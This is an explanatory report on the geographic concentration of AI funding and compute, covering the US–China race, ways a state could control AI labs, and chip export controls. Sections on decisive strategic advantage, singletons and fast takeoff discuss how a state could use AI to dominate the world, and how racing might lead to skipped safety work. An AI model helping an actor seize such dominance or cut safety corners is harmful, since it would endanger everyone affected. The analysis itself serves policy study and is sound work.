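# Geographic concentration of AI research funding and the risk of a race won by one state

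## What it would mean for one state to win an AI race

Companies in the United States and China do most of the world's most advanced artificial intelligence research, and politicians in Washington routinely describe the two countries as being in a race. "America is going to win it," President Donald Trump said in July 2025, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). People worry that one government might end up with lasting power over all the others, and that the competition might push everyone to build dangerous systems too quickly, whoever wins.

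### Who builds the most capable models

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Making one takes skilled researchers and a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Few organisations can afford it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022, against about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

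The United States also leads in private AI investment, with about 23 times China's total in 2025, though that comparison misses much of what the Chinese state spends, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual survey of the field. The countries' models are much closer. In the same survey, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026.

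A lead usually means the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current capability, which is hard to work out from a percentage gap on a performance ranking. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation put China's top models "only months behind" the American ones and call the American lead fragile.

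### How a government could take control of the result

An American company can lead in AI without the American government leading, because the company owns the model and decides who may use it and for what. To win the race, a state would therefore need some way to gain control of the model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a range of ways, of which outright seizure is the most extreme.

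Ownership is the most obvious way for a state to control AI companies. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Days earlier Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill that would take 50% of the stock of the largest AI firms for a public fund, with voting rights and board seats (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested 5% (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). A 5% stake would mostly be a claim on profits, while half the shares plus board seats would come close to control.

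A government can gain considerable control over AI companies through regulation, without owning shares in them. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks American companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. Compliance is voluntary, but The Cairo Review also describes a case in which the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, after officials came to believe that users could bypass its safeguards. Nobody had settled beforehand who had the authority to impose such a restriction. Beijing is in a stronger position because it can already steer companies through model registration, data rules, security reviews and the allocation of compute. The same article argues that this gives Beijing less reason to seize a company, and that a takeover could drive away the engineers who make the company valuable.

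A government can also use its purchases as leverage over AI companies. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. On August 27, 2026, a federal judge ruled the label unlawful, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), though Anthropic was still fighting a separate designation under another statute. A Pentagon official afterwards insisted that the company remained a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. So a company can refuse its government and win in court, but refusing is expensive and the win may not end the dispute.

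During the same dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use emergency powers under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. According to the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the government can clearly require a company to fill its orders first for a product the company already sells. It is much less clear whether the government can make a company supply something new, such as a version of Claude retrained without its safeguards, and it has rarely used the act's broader powers since the 1950s. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. Most of the act's powers were due to lapse on September 30, 2026 unless Congress extended them, according to the Congressional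 Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

All of these routes depend on a government's own companies, but a government could also steal models from another state's companies. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. Theft could therefore quickly erase a lead in models. It wouldn't relieve a shortage of chips, so a state with few chips could run fewer copies of a stolen model than the state it stole from.

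### Three things people mean by winning

People discussing an AI race tend to conflate having the best model first, using AI most widely, and gaining lasting dominance over other states. A state could achieve any one of these without the others.

Having the best model first is the meaning of winning that is closest to an actual race. The finish line is usually artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Kahl and Mitre describe as a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, raises two problems with this. It might not be obvious when a model reaches AGI, and if the two countries reach it six months apart, it is unclear what would happen in those six months to put the first in a categorically different position.

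Some of the officials in charge of American policy define winning by how widely a country's AI is used. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wants most of the world to run on American chips, models and applications, and told an audience in September 2025 that "the metric is market share". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) points out that nobody has a good way to measure that share, especially on the Chinese side. By this definition, a country could have the second-best model and still win. Campbell (2026), in *How China Caught Up on AI*, thinks China is pursuing roughly this strategy by focusing on scale and real-world adoption, while the United States pursues breakthroughs. Kahl and Mitre divide use into military use, use across the domestic economy, and control of the infrastructure that other countries build on. They consider the American position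 less secure in all three than in research.

Lasting dominance is a far stronger idea, and the standard term for it is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for a reading group, pairs it with Bostrom's term "singleton", which means a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order that is strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could choose whether to set up a singleton.

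What counts as such an advantage changes over time. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy, because the dominant power has to be safe from attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Whether being first leads to dominance

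Whether a lead of a few months could grow into dominance depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, a period in which AI automates AI research and capability rises much faster than before. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure this speed by the time between a near-human-level AI and one that far exceeds humans in almost every area. They call a takeoff fast if this takes months, weeks or even days, and slow if it takes years or decades. Grace's summary puts the gap between leading projects and their followers at a few months to a few years in some historical cases. A project three months ahead could finish a three-week takeoff before its rival begins, but the same lead would hardly matter if takeoff lasted twenty years.

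The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply that Grace published alongside the summary, thinks a small group is unlikely to dominate. New technologies usually spread, and a small group with a technical edge still does less research than the rest of the world combined. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. This is a good argument that a lone company is unlikely to take over the world, but it is weaker for a state that already has most of the world's AI compute, because that state would need a far smaller jump in productivity.

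The more serious problem for a would-be dominant state is that its rivals may be close behind. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese labs would probably soon follow any American superintelligence, so the United States would have no monopoly unless its advantage were immediately decisive. People who expect a fast takeoff, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will think such an advantage quite possible, so the commentary will mainly convince those who expect a slow one.

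### The chain of claims

The worry about concentration combines three claims: concentrated resources give one state a lead, the lead lets that state shape what follows, and pursuing the lead reduces safety investment (the money, staff, compute and time that developers devote to making AI systems less dangerous).

Any of these could be false. The United States has seven times as much compute but leads by 2.7% on performance rankings, which suggests that resources turn into capability inefficiently, or that capability spreads to competitors. A lead also doesn't automatically give a state power. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a hypothetical project in which the American government races to control AI worldwide, and they list keeping the lead and turning it into a decisive advantage as separate challenges. Kahl and Mitre write that both countries are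 tempted to cut corners on safety in the rush to compete. That seems likely, but it doesn't show that spending on safety has fallen, and a developer might also invest in safety because an accident would set it back.

A race could make AI less safe even if winning it would not give one state dominance, because believing that the winner will dominate is enough to make governments race. If that belief is wrong, everyone bears the extra risk without any state gaining dominance.

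### Why a long lead is both safer and more dangerous

Changing the size of the leader's lead can ease one problem while worsening another, which complicates policy. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) distinguishes the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get whoever holds such systems to use them for the common good. A close race makes the control problem worse. If the last part of the safety work takes six months and can only start once the rest of the system is finished, a team that stops to do it may lose the lead to a less careful one. But a close race also makes it less likely that one developer grows powerful enough to keep the benefits for itself, which helps with part of the political problem.

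Suppose, using made-up numbers, that making a new system safe takes a year, during which the leader stops advancing and the follower continues at its old pace. A leader 18 months ahead can do the work and still be six months ahead at the end, but an 18-month lead may be long enough to dominate everyone else. A leader two months ahead probably can't dominate anyone, but it also can't do the safety work without losing its lead. The follower would catch up after two months and be ten months ahead by the end of the year, perhaps having done no safety work of its own.

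Suppose the leading state is *L* months ahead, safety work takes *S* months, and a state would need a lead of *D* months to dominate. If the leader pauses for safety work, its lead shrinks to *L* − *S* months. It stays first if *L* is greater than *S*, and it can't dominate if *L* is less than *D*. The comfortable case, in which the leader has time for safety work but can't dominate, therefore requires a lead between *S* and *D*, which is possible only if *D* is greater than *S*.

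If the leader is 18 months ahead (*L*) and the safety work takes 12 months (*S*), the outcome depends on *D*, the lead needed for dominance. If *D* is 24 months, the leader is not far enough ahead to dominate, so it can be careful without threatening anyone. If *D* is four months, the leader can finish the safety work and still dominate with the six months it has left. Values in between are dangerous. If *D* is ten months, the leader can dominate now but not after a year of safety work, so a government that wants dominance has a reason to skip the work even though it is far ahead. Nobody knows *S* or *D*, and a faster takeoff would probably make *D* smaller.

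The example omits that theft can erase a lead and that a takeoff can make each month of it matter more. It also omits the difference between a country's lead and a company's. A country might be 18 months ahead of its rival while its best company is two months ahead of the next domestic company. That company can't pause for a year without losing its place, even though the country would still be ahead of its rival. To use the national lead for safety, the government would have to hold back all of its leading companies at once, and whether it could do so depends on how much control it has over them.

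The calculations also assume that only the leader stops. If both sides pause for the same year and neither cheats, the leader keeps its full lead, whether that is 18 months or two.

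## Who paid for AI in 2025 and 2026, country by country

The United States spends more on AI than China by every available count, but the ratio ranges from 4 to 1 to more than 100 to 1, depending on which spending is included. Investors, large technology companies and governments all pay for AI, and no single set of accounts covers all three.

### Private investment

Investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). American companies received 83% of it and Chinese companies less than 4%.

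| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 ($bn) | Total, 2013–25 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 757.3 |
| China | 12.4 | 131.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 34.1 |
| France | 4.4 | 15.6 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 19.6 |
| India | 4.1 | 15.4 |
| Germany | 3.9 | 17.2 |
| Israel | 3.6 | 18.5 |

Europe as a whole received $20.9 billion in 2025, more than China. But European investment grew by 7.2% that year, compared with 32.2% in China and 160.2% in the United States.

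These figures come from the data company Quid and cover venture capital, private equity and similar financing of AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They leave out acquisitions, minority stakes and stock-market listings. Including those would bring the world total to $581.7 billion. They also leave out what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own revenue, which matters more when comparing countries. The figures count money in the country that receives it, whatever its source. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi are partners in Stargate, OpenAI's plan to build data centres in the United States, so foreigners are paying for some of what looks like American AI.

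A few large deals make up much of the American total. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round, more than three times what all of China's AI companies raised that year. Without that round, the American lead would be about 20 to 1 instead of 23 to 1. California alone received $218 billion.

Much of the money has little to do with frontier research. The largest category, at $143.2 billion worldwide, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, so the research share is unknown. Most of the remainder went to companies that apply AI in other fields, such as medicine, cars or legal work.

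### The American–Chinese ratio, worked several ways

The table gives six versions of the ratio, all of them calculated from Stanford HAI's figures.

| What goes into the count | United States ($bn) | China ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | 163.6 | 1.5 | 111 to 1 |
| All private AI investment, 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 to 1 |
| The same, plus Chinese guidance funds averaged over 24 years | 285.9 | 20.1 | 14 to 1 |
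| The same, plus Chinese guidance funds averaged over 10 years | 285.9 | 30.8 | 9 to 1 |
| All private AI investment, 2013–25 | 757.3 | 131.8 | 6 to 1 |
| All private AI investment, 2013–24 | 471.4 | 119.4 | 4 to 1 |

The 23-to-1 ratio is new. The growth rates imply that American companies received about $110 billion in 2024 and Chinese companies about $9.4 billion, a ratio of roughly 12 to 1. The ratio almost doubled in a year because American investment surged, while Chinese investment grew at a healthy but much slower pace.

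The biggest omission on the Chinese side is government guidance funds, state-initiated investment funds meant both to earn returns and to serve state priorities. They raise their money from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and state banks. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced this money using company registration records in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. Because 73% of it passes through other funds first, they followed it through up to four layers of ownership until they reached a company that makes something. They found $912 billion of investment, of which $184 billion went to AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

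Beraja and colleagues place the $912 billion in the decade before mid-2023, and they show the funds' AI investments growing steadily from 2015. If the whole $184 billion was invested in those ten years, it averages $18.4 billion a year. Adding that to China's $12.4 billion of private investment cuts the American lead to about 9 to 1. An even spread over 24 years, which is almost certainly wrong, would give about $7.7 billion a year, a combined Chinese total of $20.1 billion and a lead of 14 to 1.

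Both adjusted ratios are estimates that add an average from guidance-fund data ending in 2023 to a more recent total. The funds' current spending could be higher than that average, because their AI investments were rising, or lower, because local governments have set up far fewer new funds since 2019.

The $184 billion figure also depends on a very broad definition of an AI firm. Beraja and colleagues searched companies' descriptions of their business for keywords such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and found 1.4 million AI firms in China. A company that automates warehouses would count. If only a small part of the money reached companies developing advanced models, the 23-to-1 ratio would be more accurate than the 14-to-1 ratio.

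Guidance funds also choose different companies from those private investors choose. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had produced three times as much software as state-backed ones. The state-backed firms then increased their output faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023. When a firm attracted both kinds of money, the state usually invested first, and private investors may have read this as a good sign. So the funds do get some results for their money, though Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* calls it unclear whether those results justify the cost.

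A fair comparison would also include American public money, but adding the roughly $5.9 billion in federal AI grants and contracts from 2024 would only raise the ratio from 14.2:1 to 14.5:1.

The totals since 2013 are less distorted by a single unusual year, but they also count old investments. Money invested in a Chinese start-up in 2016 probably does little to help anyone train a frontier model in 2026. More than a third of all American private AI investment since 2013 came in 2025, so the ratio of these totals understates the present gap.

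### What the largest companies spend from their own revenue

All six ratios exclude the largest sums, which are the capital spending of the biggest technology companies. Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lived assets, and for these companies it now mostly means data centres and the chips inside them. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026. That is about twice what investors put into AI companies worldwide in 2025 and, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

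Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. These are forecasts, but the companies had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, including over $210 billion in the third quarter. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. The spending has become hard to sustain from revenue alone. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more cash on operations and investment than they took in.

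China's companies spend much less, although their spending is also growing quickly. 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026) reports that Alibaba's capital spending in the same quarter was 50.5 billion yuan, or about $7.5 billion, up 60% in a year. Tencent paid out 63.6 billion yuan, according to 中财网's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026). Together they spent about $17 billion. 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！* (2026) puts their total at 131.9 billion yuan, or nearly $20 billion, apparently because it uses a different measure for Tencent. The four American companies therefore outspent the two Chinese ones by 11 or 12 to 1.

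That comparison leaves out ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which may well spend more than either of them. ByteDance doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders rely on conflicting leaks. In May, Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the company had increased its budget. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* puts the new budget at 200 billion yuan or more, up from 160 billion. Later that month, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) described discussions of a much larger budget. If ByteDance spends evenly through the year, it adds between $7.5 billion and $17.5 billion a quarter to the Chinese total. The American lead over the three Chinese companies is then somewhere between 6 to 1 and 9 to 1.

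This is probably the most useful of the ratios for judging who can afford to build frontier models, but capital spending includes things unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter. The commentator Pei Pei, in 虎嗅's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), guesses that at least 80% of Alibaba's and Tencent's spending goes to AI. The ratio also omits smaller spenders, including Oracle in the United States and Baidu in China.

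Chinese cloud companies, which rent out computers, invest almost as much relative to their cloud revenue as American ones do. The investment bank Jefferies, cited in 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026), estimates that capital spending over the four quarters to mid-2026 was 111% of cloud revenue for Chinese companies and 119% for American ones. Much of the gap in total spending therefore exists because the American companies have far larger businesses to spend from. But growth over the same year was 30% in China and 76% in the United States.

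The gap could widen further. Alibaba announced a three-year plan in 2025 to spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure, and its capital spending was 118 billion yuan in two quarters of 2026. But its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in November that the company might lower its long-term targets because of changes in government policy on compute, as 饶 reports. Alibaba expects its heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Tencent expects to stay near its present peak through 2027 and then spend less, while the American companies are promising increases. A dollar of Chinese capital spending may also buy less computing than a dollar of American spending, because US export controls affect what Chinese companies can buy.

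Companies record capital spending in their own accounts, even when they build abroad. Microsoft's accounts, for example, would include the $17.5 billion it has pledged for AI infrastructure in India. ByteDance has a $25 billion project in Thailand. A government can usually regulate a company based in its territory, but a company that builds a data centre abroad also gives the host government some power over it.

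### How much of the money pays for research

Most of this build-out doesn't go to frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's superintelligence lab) used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was 10–15%. Much of the rest goes to cloud customers and to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements in social media feeds. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

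Even frontier developers spend heavily on serving customers. According to Stanford HAI's chart of reported spending, OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, split almost evenly between research and inference (running finished models for users). Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, about 60% of it on research. As a rough guess, if the five big developers use just under half of the world's AI compute and put about half of that into research, frontier research accounts for less than a quarter of the world total.

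OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $12.4 billion on research compute in 2025, about as much as private investors put into all Chinese AI companies that year. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026.

The other three-quarters of spending also matters to a race. A company can move chips from inference to research if it serves fewer customers, and a government that wanted faster progress might order it to. Revenue from customers also pays for the next round of research. But total spending is a poor way to compare research effort, because most of it goes to commercial business.

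Adding private investment to capital spending would be misleading because it can count the same money twice. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so an investor's dollar can go to OpenAI, then to Microsoft as rent, and then into a new data centre.

### Public money, promised and spent

American public funding is tiny next to these sums. The federal government committed about $20.4 billion to AI-related grants, contracts and similar agreements between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent that much in about nine days in the third quarter of 2026. Grants made up $15.9 billion of the federal total. In 2024, the National Science Foundation and the health department each provided roughly 40% of the grant money, while the Defense Department provided most of the much smaller sum for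 contracts.

European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts over the same period, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. American contracts came to $3.9 billion. The US government's total is more than five times the European figure because it also includes grants, for which Europe has no comparable records. Even the comparison between contracts is uncertain, since many European records give the maximum value of a contract and governments may have spent less.

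The Chinese state has put in much more than either, if the guidance-fund estimates are even roughly right. In March 2025 it also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, but the announcement is not evidence of spending, and the headline figure doesn't show how much is for AI. That share may be well below the total, as it was for the guidance funds. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts their committed capital over two decades at 7.7 trillion yuan, or $1.1 trillion, of which nearly a quarter went to AI-related firms by 2023. Another state fund, known as the Big Fund, started with 138.7 billion yuan for the chip industry, which Chinese AI depends on, but the AI ratios above may not include that money.

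The largest American initiatives are also hard to price. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, putting the Department of Energy in charge of a national effort to speed up science with AI. Stanford HAI mentions a comparison between its ambition and that of the Manhattan Project. Only Congress can appropriate money, so the order alone doesn't show how large the budget is. Stargate does have a price, between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029, but it is a private venture, even though its backers announced it at the White House.

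Elsewhere the announcements are large and the recorded spending is small:

- **European Union.** EU countries build supercomputers together through a body called EuroHPC. Publicly backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, so this programme has produced real machines. France and Portugal have plans for much larger data centres.
- **United Kingdom.** The government awarded $454 million in AI contracts in 2024, more than a quarter of its total since 2013. OpenAI has also extended Stargate to Britain through a partnership.
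- **Gulf states.** Amazon and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, announced a $5 billion infrastructure deal in May 2025. The United Arab Emirates has plans for 5 gigawatts of data centres. For scale, all the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026.
- **India.** Besides Microsoft's pledge, Amazon promised more than $35 billion by 2030, for logistics as well as AI. Private investors put $4.1 billion into Indian AI companies in 2025.

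Most of the money pledged for AI in India comes from foreign companies, as does much of the funding for what governments elsewhere call national AI infrastructure. Companies may cancel or delay these projects, particularly if their cash flow worsens.

### What other countries can do

No country outside the top two can realistically match American spending on its own. OpenAI's compute bill for 2025 was nearly three times all private AI investment in the United Kingdom. These countries can pool resources, build more modest systems of their own, or rely on one of the leaders for access, and many are trying a mix.

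Pooling resources makes the most sense for Europe, which already attracts more private AI investment than China when its countries are counted together. But its investment is far less focused on generative AI, and European companies in that field received only $3.2 billion in 2025. European governments already share supercomputers through EuroHPC, but sharing a frontier developer would be harder because they would have to agree on who runs it and where the jobs go.

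Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, considers what would happen if Europe tripled its share of world AI compute, from about 5% to 15%, by 2031. Large data centres take years to build, so even if Europe decided in 2026 to build them, most of the new capacity would arrive in 2030 or 2031. That would be too late to influence a race that ends in the next few years, but useful if the race is slower or never has a clear finish.

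A country can build its own AI system for less money if it doesn't try to match the most advanced models. France's Mistral AI has annualised revenue of about $400 million, compared with $25 billion for OpenAI, so a much smaller developer can at least find customers. Nvidia, the American chip designer, works with local telecommunications companies to build what it calls AI factories inside a country's borders. These let a government keep its data at home and decide who uses the machines, but it still depends on Nvidia for the next generation of chips.

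The third option is to rely on a leader, which the United States is encouraging. A 2025 executive order set up a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications, supported by federal financing. OpenAI has Stargate partnerships in Britain, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, India, Norway and Argentina. The customer gets much better models than it could build, at a small fraction of the cost. But it can lose them if the supplier or the supplier's government changes its mind, and the US government has already restricted access to one frontier model, Fable 5.

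Europe 2031 argues that hosting a meaningful share of the world's compute offers some protection, since foreign companies and governments would "think twice" before cutting off a region they depend on. This is plausible for a region with many data centres, especially while compute is scarce. The argument is weaker for a country with only one or two, because their owner could move the work elsewhere. The host can seize the buildings, but the model's owner can withdraw the model and the chip supplier can stop sending replacement chips.

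Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can partly reduce a country's dependence on foreign AI developers. Epoch AI describes Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind the best closed models. A country that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the Chinese or US government decides, provided it has the chips to run it. It would still depend on the developer for the next version, and developers have no obligation to keep releasing their best models openly.

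## US chip export controls and China's position in AI research

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines and parts Chinese companies need to make their own. The policy tests whether a state can turn a huge advantage in compute into a lasting lead in AI. So far, China has a severe shortage of chips, but its best models are only months behind the best American ones.

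### What the controls restrict

The controls cover finished chips, chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. For most sales of advanced chips to China, the Bureau's default is to refuse.

The main measure for finished chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800. Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents.

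Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, are the most important chipmaking equipment. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy them, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and riskier. Epoch AI expects this to hold SMIC at roughly the 5-nanometre level until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the Taiwanese process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

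High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. AI models require moving enormous amounts of data between memory and the processor, so a fast processor with slow memory sits idle much of the time.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government also claims authority over the many foreign-made chips whose makers used certain American technology. This is why a Taiwanese factory can't sell freely to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

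### Four years of tightening and loosening

A year after the first controls, the Bureau closed loopholes for chips and equipment, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. It added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls in December 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

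The US then loosened its controls. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a successor to the H100, and the Bureau implemented this in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Bureau now reviews applications to export chips of that class case by case. The seller must show that the exports won't make American customers wait longer, an independent American laboratory must test the shipments, and China can receive at most half as many of each product as American customers have. The Institute for Progress, in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

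Far fewer Nvidia H200 chips have reached China than the US approved. In July, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Part of the reason was that Beijing required its own import licences. ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

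Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the chips cost about $30,000 each, which is a guess, Nvidia sold around 80,000 of them.

### How Chinese companies get around the controls

Smugglers move chips and whole servers into China through other countries. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, which would be about a third of all the compute in China. Trade records offer some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons,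 but this discrepancy is very large.

Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, also conceded to senators in December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Politicians are particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some of those chips may have gone to China. Huang denies having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

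Chinese companies could also rent chips instead of importing them. A company in Beijing could train a model in a Malaysian data centre on chips it couldn't legally bring into China. As late as April 2026, Epoch AI described this as generally permitted.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, is meant to stop most remote access to advanced chips by Chinese companies. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant compute to a company with headquarters in China, wherever the data centre is. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant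 compute as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier data centre holds.

It is too early to judge the new rule, because data centres that already had Chinese customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems. This exemption could be hard to police, since the chips used to recommend videos on a social media feed can also train a language model.

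### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of world compute range from 5% to 15%, mainly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Chips by the country where they ended up, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% |

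All three come from Epoch AI. The cluster estimate adds up the large groups of connected chips that researchers could find from public information, so it depends heavily on what companies disclose. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part of this data as a lower bound because so little is public. The share could be too high or too low, since the data also miss clusters outside China.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates ownership by assigning chip sales to buyers, but it leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total is about 20 million and China's recorded holdings are about one million, or 5%. Adding the median smuggling estimate would raise China's share to 8 or 9%, and the highest estimate would raise it to about 13%.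 Smuggling could therefore explain much of the disagreement between the estimates.

The number of state-backed clusters is less useful for judging a race, because a small research cluster counts as much as one with hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Huawei and the Horinger data centre

China's main alternative to foreign chips is Huawei's Ascend series. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million of these in 2026, nearly double the previous year's number, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's expected output provides less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's (about 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). On paper, Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100.

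Even this output depends partly on foreign components. About a third of the 1.5 million chips will use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or obtained from smugglers. Half will use slower Chinese memory, and only about a sixth will use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times China's domestic HBM supply for 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

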